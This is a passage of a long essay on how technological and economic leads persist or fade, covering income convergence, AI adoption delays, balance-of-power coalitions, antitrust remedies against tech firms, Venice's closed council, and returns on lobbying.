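| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The extra wait for new technologies outside the West shrank from 42 years to about three, but the gap in how intensively they were used more than doubled. Over the same period, average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's growth model, the changes in arrival and use produce about three-quarters of this widening. Late arrival explains a large part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explains it in the twentieth.

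They don't explain why poorer countries use technology less. Poverty itself may be a cause, which the model could miss because it assumes demand for technology rises only in proportion to income. But when they let demand rise faster than income, the gap in use still widened almost as quickly. A more serious weakness is that they had to infer arrival dates from the shape of the curves, and only 65 percent of the estimates were plausible and precise enough to use.

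Mobile networks may have broken the pattern. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, also found a widening gap in use for technologies invented before 1990. Among the six newer technologies they added, 4G networks arrived in the average country within two years. They put the intensity of use in developing countries at 135 percent of the level in advanced economies, but their data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, including people who have no phone. Access to a chatbot that anyone can open is likewise a poor measure of how much a country's businesses produce with it.

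### Whether poor countries have been catching up

Comin and Mestieri's income figures stop in 2000, just as poor countries began to do better. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) compared countries' incomes with their growth over the following ten years. The gap between rich and poor countries widened by 0.5 percent a year from 1985 to 1995, but narrowed by 0.7 percent a year from 2005 to 2015.

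These rates apply to the logarithm of the income ratio. At 0.7 percent a year, a ratio of 25 to 1 would fall to about 5 to 1 in a century and to about 2.2 to 1 in two. Historically, divergence has been much stronger. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the ratio between the richest and poorest countries rose fivefold between 1870 and 1990.

Kremer and colleagues attribute the shift toward income convergence both to faster growth in poorer countries and to slower growth in the richest. In *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian attribute it mainly to poorer countries growing faster, and date the start of this slow catching up to the mid-1990s. Kremer and colleagues also found that countries converged on 17 of the 20 measures of schooling, policy and institutions they could compare over time, though they don't claim that this caused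 incomes to converge.

Acemoglu and Molina, in *Converging to Converge?*, object that the result depends on leaving out country fixed effects. These allow for lasting differences between countries, such as in geography or institutions, by giving each country its own long-run level of income. Including them changes the test to whether a country grows faster when it is below its own level, rather than whether poor countries gain on rich ones. Kremer and colleagues reply that fixed effects remove the variation they want to study. They also found that when the effects were allowed to change each decade, they converged across countries.

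The simpler measure is the right one for the size of the gap, because a poor country that closes half the gap has done so whatever the reason. Acemoglu and Molina's objection matters more for forecasting. If lasting differences still keep countries apart, two decades of convergence don't show that the rest of the gap will close. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be a blip, and they cite researchers who measured growth from 1960 onward and found no convergence.

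Confidence in the trend has since weakened. In January 2026, Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian published the essay *We Were Wrong About Convergence*. Another essay on the same blog, ChatGDP, refers to evidence that rich and poor countries are already diverging again.

### Catching up after AI

That second essay on ChatGDP, by a grant maker who funds work on economic growth, is about how AI would affect the income gap between rich and poor countries. Income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800, judging by estimates for West Africa as a whole, and is about 25 times Mali's today. The essay assumes that AI raises growth in the leading economies as machines take over more tasks, and that poorer countries get the same boost after a fixed delay.

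As in Davidson's example, a fixed delay produces a widening gap while growth is speeding up. Suppose full automation adds b to a country's yearly growth rate, and the follower gets the same boost D years later. By the time both have fully automated, the income ratio has risen by a factor of

e^(b × D)

In the central scenario, growth rises to 18 percent a year (b is about 0.16) and D is 10 years, so the factor is about five. This matches the essay's finding that, after 25 years, the delay leaves incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

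| Delay | Ratio rises, if growth gains 3 points | Ratio rises, if growth gains 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 years | 1.3 times | 5 times |
| 20 years | 1.8 times | 25 times |

In the model, the lead stops compounding once both sides have automated, because they then get the same boost. The model probably overstates how fully followers would automate. Rasmus Andersen pointed out in comments on a draft that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity, and Comin and Mestieri's data support him. A country that automated only half as much as the leader would keep growing more slowly, and the relative gap between them would keep widening.

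The ten-year delay is a guess, which the essay links to wages. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. In the model, the delay equals the time machines take to halve in cost, multiplied by the number of halvings a poorer country has to wait for. With a wage gap of that size, the delay is about 15 years if costs halve every three years, and five if they halve every year. Very rapid progress in robots would therefore shorten the delay, but each year of delay would matter more.

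### Which routes to catching up would remain

Past followers caught up through cheap labor, trade, migration and espionage, and AI would affect each of these differently.

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end the advantage of cheap labor. The few poor countries that became rich mostly started with low-wage exports and reinvested the earnings. According to the ChatGDP essay, there is no reason why Ethiopia's garment industry would become more competitive once robots can sew. But it says that if AI can do office work long before it can do physical work, poorer countries could specialize in making things and might do well.

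Trade in AI is faster than trade in machines ever was, because a company can sell its newest model worldwide on the day of release. But an American mill owner who bought a British loom could take it apart, and Britain couldn't switch it off. Someone who rents AI over the internet never receives the model itself, and the seller can end the service at any time. Trade could therefore spread the use of AI quickly while sellers keep control of it. Open-weight models are an exception, since a buyer with enough chips can keep running them.

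Espionage could become more effective. A stolen drawing of a jet engine doesn't include the skill to make one, but a stolen AI model is a file that performs exactly like the original. However, the chips that run it are as hard to copy as jet engines, and the file doesn't include the skill to build the next model.

If AI systems come to do the research, migrants like Slater will have less knowledge to carry abroad, but AI might replace some of what migrants used to bring. The ChatGDP essay imagines a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough chemical engineers and gets the expertise from an AI system instead. If AI can teach tacit skills, or make up for their absence, it would help narrow the gap in technology use that has kept poorer countries behind since 1900. The essay doubts that this would outweigh expensive capital, unreliable electricity and low wages. That doubt is plausible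 for factories, but poorer countries could gain much sooner in work that needs only a computer and good advice.

### Rivals missing from the record

Every follower in the table survived long enough to catch up, but other leads ended in conquest. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese fighters and lost about 50 men. Britain then ruled Sudan for more than half a century, so nobody can measure how long an independent Sudan would have needed to match British weapons.

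How long a lead lasts depends on which rival it is measured against. By Bairoch's estimates, India made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 but less than 2 percent in 1900, after Britain had taken control of it. By 1900 the United States had overtaken Britain in manufacturing, but Britain still produced more than ten times as much as India. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years, but 80 years after the first test only nine countries had the bomb. Many of the others chose not to build one, and some gave up under pressure.

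Leaving out conquered rivals makes leads look less dangerous to the follower than they were. Suppose that out of ten large leads, seven fade within five years and three end with the leader conquering the follower. A historian who studies only the surviving rivals will find that leads last at most five years, although three of the ten were permanent for the follower.

The short leads in the table are better evidence about the United States and China, which both have scientists, factories and nuclear weapons, than about countries with none of these. Even between equals, the evidence is limited, because these leads come from periods when the leader either couldn't destroy its rival's program or decided not to try.

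## Coalitions and antitrust as checks on a leader

Germany and the Soviet Union caught up with a leader mostly through their own efforts. Followers can also act together to hold a leader back. States can ally against a stronger state, and governments can use antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and cartels, against a dominant company.

### Why a lead might provoke its own limit

Balance-of-power theory holds that no state dominates for long, because its growing strength frightens its rivals into resisting. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known modern advocate, wrote that "in international politics, success leads to failure". Randall Schweller quotes the line in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) but argues that states often join the stronger side instead, to share in its gains.

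Defense Priorities, an American foreign policy institute, distinguishes "internal balancing", in which a state builds up its own capabilities, from "external balancing", in which it forms alliances. Waltz counted copying a leader's technology as internal balancing, so China's effort to match American AI models is partly internal balancing. In the equation dA/dt = c × Aᵖ, balancing means that a follower's c rises as the leader pulls ahead. If the response is strong enough, the ratio of the leader's A to the follower's stops rising even when p is above 1.

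Stephen Walt revised the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states balance against threats, and that a strong state is more threatening if it is close, has forces suited to attack and seems aggressive. This helps explain why most of Western Europe sided with the United States in the Cold War against the weaker but much nearer Soviet Union.

### How often states have balanced

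Balance-of-power theory was developed to explain modern Europe, and most of the evidence for it comes from there. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests it elsewhere, using eight case studies from 900 BCE to 1900 CE that include ancient Assyria, India, China and Rome, and the Americas before and after Columbus. The usual outcome was hegemony, in which one state effectively controls the foreign policy of others. In China, for example, the state of Qin conquered its last six major rivals between 230 and 221 BCE.

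Kaufman and colleagues also looked for cases where states tried to balance against a rising power and failed. They concluded that the record outside Europe contradicts many standard beliefs about how states respond to such a power. Europe's own balance may have depended partly on new powers from its edges, such as Russia and later the United States, which joined the opposing side when one state threatened to dominate the continent. Today there is no great power outside the international system that could do the same.

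These cases may exaggerate the danger in one respect. In farming societies, wealth and soldiers came from land, so each conquest helped supply the next. A modern conqueror gains much less from seizing a country whose wealth lies in its people's skills. But if AI makes those skills less important, conquest could become worthwhile again as a way to seize chips and power plants.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over five centuries European states frequently allied against a dominant power on the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. When power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and alliances with it became larger and more common. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers wanting access to markets more than they wanted other great powers' territory.

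A country that leads in AI and sells it abroad looks more like a sea power than a land power, because it offers other countries something useful and does not need to invade them. The comparison would fail if its AI produced weapons that could disarm a rival, because distance would then give little protection.

### Why coalitions fail

Every country threatened by a leader benefits when another country restrains that leader. Suppose ten countries face the same leader, and each $1 billion that one of them spends on resistance saves each of the ten $300 million. The group saves $3 billion for every $1 billion spent, but the country that spends it saves only $300 million, so no country spends anything. A country with far more at stake than the others might act alone.

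A leader can make free riding more attractive by rewarding states that stay out of a coalition. Prussia made peace with revolutionary France in 1795 and stayed out of the wars against it for 11 years. When Prussia fought Napoleon in 1806, it lost most of its army within weeks. France's enemies needed seven coalitions and 23 years to defeat it for good.

States may also disagree about which rival is more dangerous. European governments that stop buying American AI to avoid dependence on the United States could help China, and avoiding Chinese AI could likewise help the United States. Kaufman and colleagues point out that states may reasonably side with a strong, distant power against a weaker neighbor, then discover too late that they have helped the more dangerous of the two.

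A coalition that waits too long can become too weak to check the leader. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. The table shows how long a leader starting with that share would take to match the output of everyone else combined, or of a coalition that produces half of that.

| Leader grows faster by | Time to match everyone else | Time to match a coalition of half |
|---|---|---|
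| 3 points a year | 37 years | 14 years |
| 10 points a year | 11 years | 4 years |
| 30 points a year | 3.7 years | 16 months |
| 100 points a year | 13 months | 5 months |

Other countries would have decades to organize if the leader's growth advantage were 3 percentage points, but at 30 points a half-strength coalition would have less time than many governments need to negotiate a treaty. Output is only a rough guide to power, however, since a much smaller country with nuclear weapons can still deter an invasion.

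### What countries have done about AI so far

The largest joint effort by countries behind the frontier is European. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for "gigafactories", shared AI data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip did the work of two and a half Nvidia H100s, five gigafactories with about 500,000 chips in total would have roughly the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic alone was using in December 2025. Europe would probably have to buy most of the chips from American companies, so the project would reduce its dependence on American data centers more than on American hardware.

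In a January 2026 speech at Davos, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to act together. He said Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

Such a coalition would have more leverage over supplies than over computing power. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. Together these countries could slow any leader. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense, so withholding supplies from it would be an enormous risk.

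Sabotage avoids the free-rider problem because one determined state can carry it out alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state bids for sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to bombing data centers. Each state expects this, so it holds back.

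Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. A bid for AI dominance has no equally clear starting point, and a company could make its most important advances in software without visibly changing its data centers. A rival that waited for proof might act too late, but acting on suspicion could start a war over an ordinary training run. A threat of force is more believable against a project that endangers a nuclear power's survival than against an economy that merely grows faster.

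The two leading countries have also begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Such talks could make accidents and sabotage less likely. Nothing announced limits the size of either country's lead, and an agreement between them would do little for countries behind both.

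### Whether a peaceful lead would alarm anyone in time

A leader that grew through trade would cause less alarm than one that massed troops, even if it ended up just as dominant. By Walt's criteria, it would be powerful without seeming aggressive. Its customers would get cheaper medicine and software, and their loss of independence might become clear only years later.

Britain took years to respond even to an obvious military buildup. Germany passed laws to expand its navy in 1898 and 1900. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, but had still made no binding alliance with either when war began in 1914. Outsiders could count Germany's battleships, and today they can count data centers using satellite images and electricity records, but they can't see how capable the models inside are or how much research AI is doing.

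China has already responded to the American lead by building its own chips and models, and the United States restricts chip exports to preserve that lead. So a great power that regards the leader as an enemy would probably react early, mostly through internal balancing. A broad coalition is much less likely to form in time. The countries that could add most to it are American allies and customers, and the history of sea powers suggests they would stay close to the leader as long as it kept trading with them on good terms.

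### What antitrust law can do

Unlike a state, a company is subject to a government, which needs no coalition to order it to change or break up.

In the United States, however, a company may legally become a monopoly by making a better product. The government has to show that the company gained or kept its position by improper means, such as shutting out rivals. Google, which is appealing a ruling that it monopolized internet search, argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). An AI company that improved its models faster by having its existing models do the research might therefore pull far ahead without breaking the law.

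When a company breaks antitrust law, a court can impose a structural remedy, which splits it up, or a conduct remedy, which restricts how it does business. In the classic breakup, the Supreme Court in 1911 upheld an order that divided Standard Oil into 34 companies. Standard Oil's share of American oil refining had already fallen from about 90 percent around 1880 to roughly two-thirds, as competitors developed new oil fields. The breakup limited the company's power but did not reduce its owners' wealth. Shareholders received stock in all the successor companies, and John D. Rockefeller became richer as those stocks rose.

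The antitrust case against the Bell telephone company ended in 1956 with a conduct remedy. Bell kept its equipment maker, Western Electric, but had to stay out of most other industries and license nearly 8,000 existing patents for free, including those on the transistor. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured the effect by counting later patents that cited Bell's. Such citations by other companies rose by about 17 percent in the first five years. None of the increase came from telecommunications, where Bell could still shut out competing equipment makers.

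An AI equivalent might require a leader to publish its older models or training methods. The Bell result suggests that this would help companies in other fields more than it would help direct rivals, especially if the leader still controlled the data centers or apps those rivals needed.

### How long the cases take

The table measures each case from the government's lawsuit to the trial court's remedy or dismissal, except Standard Oil, which it measures to the Supreme Court's decision.

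| Case | Filed | Decided | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | May 1911 | 4.5 years | Breakup |
| Bell | January 1949 | January 1956 | 7 years | Free patents, limits on new businesses |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | November 2002 | 4.5 years | Limits on conduct |
| Google search | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4.9 years | Limits on conduct, under appeal |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | 4.9 years | Dismissed, under appeal |
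| Google advertising | January 2023 | September 2026 | 3.7 years | Limits on conduct, under appeal |

A judge ordered the breakup of Microsoft in 2000. An appeals court threw out that order a year later but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly on operating systems. Some people credit the antitrust case with making Microsoft too cautious to crush the young Google, which is plausible but hard to prove.

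Vaheesan (2026) acknowledges in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google won its dominance in search with a better product. Google then paid device makers and phone companies to make its search engine the default, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. A year later he banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some data with rivals, but he let the payments continue. One of his reasons was that AI had made Google's monopoly less secure.

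State governments appealing that decision argue that Google can use the money from its lead to extend it. Unless the court bans payments for default status, they say, Google will stay "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

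In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had tied its tool for managing ad space to an ad exchange that publishers needed, which forced them to use the tool. She refused to make Google sell the tool or the exchange, and chose what Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* calls "behavioral fixes". Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, argues that both judges left Google with the means it had used to break the law.

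The Meta case shows how a market can change during a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of monopolizing social networking among friends and family. After a trial, Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case, ruling that Meta was not a monopoly because it now competed with video apps such as TikTok. Meta says posts by friends make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC was still trying to revive the case in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

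According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, American enforcers are now "0-3" in their attempts to break up big technology companies. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

AI leads are far shorter than these cases. First place among AI models changed hands five times between November 2025 and June 2026, so a company sued while it had the best model would probably have lost that lead by the time of the trial. The shortest case in the table lasted 44 months, long enough for a capability that doubles every four months to grow about 2,000-fold. A lawsuit would therefore end too late to check a lead that compounds, and would be unnecessary if the lead faded within months.

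Antitrust law is better suited to advantages that last for years, such as control of chips, cloud computing or the apps people use to reach AI. It also works much faster against mergers, because companies usually have to notify the government before a large deal and delay hurts them. Nvidia agreed to buy the chip designer Arm in September 2020. The FTC sued in December 2021, and Nvidia dropped the deal two months later. But AI companies have found a way around such reviews. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection and paid to license its technology, without buying the company.

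### Acting early or waiting

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argue for acting before anyone monopolizes AI, and the slowness of antitrust lawsuits strengthens their case. Their options include regulating AI companies like utilities, with rules on their prices and products, funding competitors, and creating a public AI provider.

Goldstein and Salib think that even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, the best response might be "nothing, at least for now". They draw on work by the 2025 Nobel laureates in economics Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that companies innovate most when competition pushes them to develop new products but still lets them earn extra profit from those products. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may be close to this point, with about four companies at the frontier and cheaper competitors some months behind.

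They object most strongly to utility-style regulation, where the government accepts one dominant supplier and controls its prices and quality. They want many companies to make large bets, most of which will fail, because even leading researchers disagree about how to improve AI. They also doubt that a public provider would add much when private investment is already so large. They note that the proposals conflict, since utility regulation manages a monopoly while funding competitors is meant to prevent one.

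The case for waiting is good as long as the leader's advantage keeps fading. Its weak point is the assumption that governments could still step in later. If a company automated its research and stopped selling its best models, its advantage could become enormous within a year, while a remedy would take about five years. Goldstein and Salib also judge market power mainly by prices, quality and innovation, which leaves out how a dominant company could use its political influence. They set aside the markets for chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated.

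Short of utility regulation, governments could review mergers and staff-hiring deals now and require the reports on automated research that Chan and colleagues suggest. Both steps would leave companies free to compete and would let governments respond sooner if a lead began to compound.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Antitrust law also forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, which could make it harder for AI companies to slow down together for safety. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety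 talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

Under American law, similar public statements don't usually prove an agreement, so the plaintiffs will probably need evidence of private coordination. But the suit could discourage companies from talking even if it fails. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its November 2026 publication *AI & Antitrust*.

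A joint slowdown could either narrow or protect the leaders' advantage. If the leading companies paused for six months and followers six months behind kept working, the followers could catch up. An agreement that also bound the followers would preserve the ranking and spare the leaders from racing each other. A government that allowed such an agreement would have to decide which companies it covered and who could check that they were slowing down for safety rather than profit.

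### National champions

A government may not want to weaken its own leading company while a foreign rival is close behind. This concern partly determined the outcome of the Bell case. The Defense Department depended on Bell for military research and missile systems, and pressed the Justice Department not to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

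Scaling laws partly support the argument in AI. If a court split a company and its compute in half, each successor's model would have only about 11 percent more reducible loss, using the exponent of 0.155. But when a company's compute grows fourfold a year, losing half of it sets the company back six months, which is close to the entire American lead over China. The United States could avoid some of that setback by breaking up companies differently, for example by separating chips or cloud computing from AI models. But as long as it sees itself in a race with other states, it will be less willing to restrain its leading companies.

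## Whether concentrated wealth captures the institutions that could limit it

A government may choose not to limit its leading companies because it needs them, or it may fail to limit them because their owners have enough influence to prevent it. People who fear the second possibility describe a cycle in which wealth buys influence, influence changes the rules, and the new rules protect the wealth.

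### How Venice's richest families closed their council

In medieval Venice, rich merchants eventually captured the institutions that could have limited their wealth. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) reconstructs this history from council lists, contracts and marriage records. At first, trade with the eastern Mediterranean spread power more widely. Newly rich merchants stopped the doge, the city's ruler, from passing his office to his son, and in 1172 they gained a parliament, later known as the Great Council. They also used a contract called the colleganza, in which an investor at home put up the money and a traveling merchant did the trading for a share of the profit, so someone with no capital could grow rich.

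Puga and Trefler collected 8,178 names from the council's lists for 1261 to 1296. In the earliest lists, 162 families held seats, and 21 of them held half. By the 1290s, 47 of the 162 had lost all their seats, and 50 new families, most of them traders, held 13 percent.

The established families responded by changing the rules. After four failed attempts, they won a vote in 1297 that made it easy for recent council members to stay and hard for outsiders to join. By 1323 a man could sit on it only if his father and grandfather had. The next year, a new law barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which shut out the poor. The state also took over the galleys that carried silk and spices, and let only nobles bid to run them.

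Commoners, meaning merchants from families with no seats, then almost vanished from the surviving colleganza contracts.

| Period | Surviving contracts | Contracts involving commoners | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1073–1200 | 65 | 27 | 42% |
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 30 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 22 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 1 | 3% |

The contracts in the last row all come from one notary. In his records, commoners took part in 7 of 44 contracts just before the law and 1 of 34 after it. A drop that large would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the contracts are suggestive but not conclusive.

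The galley records are stronger evidence. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 people from 17 noble families owned 38 percent of all galley shares. Some used this control to fix prices. In 1506, one merchant told his son to collude with the other galley operators to push down the price of wool in Valencia, and they colluded again to raise it in Venice. Nearly all the leading galley families had been powerful before 1297. No wealth records cover the whole period, so nobody knows how fast their share of the city's wealth grew.

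The rich families also had to prevent a revolt. In Puga and Trefler's model, whether they can do so depends on how many people each new rule hurts. Suppose 50 of every 100 Venetians are too poor to hope for a council seat, and each council member is worth four outsiders in a fight because the council controls the state's forces. Ten members are then just strong enough to exclude the 40 merchants who want seats. Restricting trade hurts the poor as well, so the ten members would face 90 opponents. They would need to recruit ten of them, because 20 members can hold off the remaining 80.

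The real council did much the same. It admitted 107 families that had held no seats just before 1297, and grew from about 415 members to about 950. After an armed uprising in 1310, it created the secretive Council of Ten, which soon had its own police force. By the same logic, if AI gave rulers much better weapons or surveillance, each insider would be more powerful, and a smaller group could keep everyone else out of power.

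### How Britain overcame a hereditary veto

Britain also had a hereditary chamber dominated by rich landowners, the House of Lords. In 1909 a Liberal government proposed new taxes on land and high incomes to pay for pensions and battleships. The Lords rejected the budget, although by convention they left taxes to the elected House of Commons. The Liberals stayed in power through two elections in 1910, and the king agreed to appoint hundreds of new lords if the chamber kept resisting. The Lords gave way and passed the Parliament Act of 1911, which ended their veto over taxes and let them only delay most other laws.

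Venice's council had admitted newcomers to secure its closure, whereas the British government threatened to create enough new lords to outvote the old families. It could do so because landowners no longer controlled the House of Commons. Parliament had extended the vote in 1832, partly from fear of revolt, and again in 1867 and 1884, as the parties competed for new supporters. About 60 percent of men could vote by then. The rich were also divided, since many manufacturers backed the Liberals.

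Britain's top tax rate on inherited estates rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 80 percent in 1949. The richest 1 percent held roughly two-thirds of the country's wealth before the First World War and about a fifth by the 1980s. Two world wars caused part of that fall, so political reform doesn't explain all of it. But reform did remove a veto that landowners could have used against later taxes.

### Whose preferences become law

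Modern democracies rarely exclude people from politics as openly as Venice did, so researchers look for statistical signs that policy follows the wishes of the rich. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known test in 2014, using 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles and checked whether the change took place within four years.

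Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income and affluent Americans each predicted policy when tested separately, with coefficients of 0.64 and 0.81. When they put both groups and organized interests into one model, the coefficient for middle-income Americans fell to 0.03, while the coefficient for the affluent fell only to 0.76. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

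But the two groups want nearly the same things. The correlation between their views is 0.94, or 0.78 after correcting for survey error. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, simulated data with the lower correlation and a true coefficient of about 0.4 for the middle. The estimate still showed essentially no influence for the middle in more than 20 percent of trials. He also calculated that the published result was only about 2.5 times as likely if the true coefficient was 0.03, which is almost no influence, as if it was 0.41.

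Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, instead counted how often each group got the policy it wanted. Majorities of middle-income and rich respondents agreed on 89.6 percent of the same questions and disagreed on the other 185.

| Who wanted the change | Adopted | Not adopted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in favor, middle opposed | 40 | 67 | 37% |
| Middle in favor, rich opposed | 20 | 58 | 26% |

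The rich got their way in 98 of the 185 cases, or 53 percent. Some of their wins had little to do with protecting wealth, such as access to an abortion pill that most middle-income people opposed.

The rich and the middle class both won mostly by stopping changes. The rich stopped 74 percent of the changes that only the middle class wanted, while the middle class stopped 63 percent of those that only the rich wanted. Much of the protection for the rich therefore came from how hard it is to pass any law in the United States. That difficulty helps people whose fortunes are already outgrowing everyone else's, because they need only defeat new taxes.

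Gilens had also reached his conclusion by looking only at proposals on which the support of two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. A comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026) shows how this can mislead. Suppose lawmakers give rich and poor equal weight. If 70 percent of the rich and 30 percent of the poor support one proposal, and the reverse is true of another, both average 50 percent support and are equally likely to pass. The views of the poor then seem to make no difference, even though lawmakers give them as much weight as the views of the rich.

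Enns (2026) tested Gilens's method in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, using simulated data in which rich and poor had equal influence. The method gave coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found in the real data. Enns also showed that the data can't establish the opposite conclusion. When he simulated a government that ignored the poor completely, the estimates from a corrected method still showed them having influence.

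His simulations kept one pattern from the real data: proposals pass more often when the affluent like them more than the poor do. Gelman thought this sounded close to Gilens's original point. Enns doubts that this pattern benefits the affluent, since proposals that most of them oppose also pass more often when the poor oppose them even more.

None of these studies measures the influence of billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gelman and Enns agree that influence probably rises steeply above that level. The surveys also cover only proposals that had already become public issues, so they can't show who keeps an idea from being proposed.

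Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if lawmakers represented only the middle class. Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that people can get what they want because the affluent happen to want it too. His objection would matter much more after full automation, when most people could no longer rely on owners of capital to want the same tax policies they do.

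### What lobbying earns

The return on lobbying is a more direct measure of what money buys. In 2004 Congress temporarily cut the tax on foreign profits that American companies brought home. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, used companies' tax disclosures to calculate that those that lobbied for the cut gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for it.

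That figure includes the entire tax saving as a return on lobbying, although Congress might have passed the cut anyway. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, called earlier evidence of high returns largely descriptive. They tried to isolate the effect of lobbying with instrumental variables, which are factors that change how much a company lobbies without otherwise affecting what it gains.

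Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tracked 538 energy policies, including those that failed, through the Congress of 2007 and 2008, which enacted 45 of them. In her model, coalitions of coal, oil, nuclear and renewable energy companies choose how much to spend for or against each policy. A coalition that faced no other lobbying would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chances of enactment by 1.2 percentage points. But the average policy was worth over $500 million to a coalition, so that change was worth over $6 million. Kang estimated the average return on lobbying at 137 to 152 percent.

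Opposing lobbies canceled about a fifth of each other's direct effect. On average, all lobbying combined changed a policy's chance of passing by only 0.05 percentage points. A company can therefore profit from lobbying that rarely changes what Congress does.

Companies spend surprisingly little on lobbying if it pays so well. The 42 largest energy companies and trade associations in Kang's data spent $401 million over two years, or about one dollar a year for every $8,000 of the companies' sales. One explanation is that the first dollars achieve the most. Kang assumes that each coalition spends until another dollar would only just pay for itself, so a high average return doesn't mean that further spending would be profitable. Another is that a company shares many of the benefits with rivals that spent nothing.

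Firms spend more on lobbying when more is at stake. The economist Ashwin Rode and a coauthor used a prediction market to estimate how a 2009 climate bill would change companies' market values, and found that companies with more to gain or lose spent more on lobbying over it.

Kang's figures imply that this kind of lobbying does little to make wealth compound. At her average return, the $401 million would have earned about $600 million, or 0.04 percent of the companies' $1.6 trillion in assets. Taxes and spending that reduce large fortunes by even 1 percent a year would far exceed that gain. But her estimate covers only attempts to pass or stop energy legislation in one Congress. It leaves out pressure on regulators and the value of laws that nobody dared to propose.

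### AI companies in American politics

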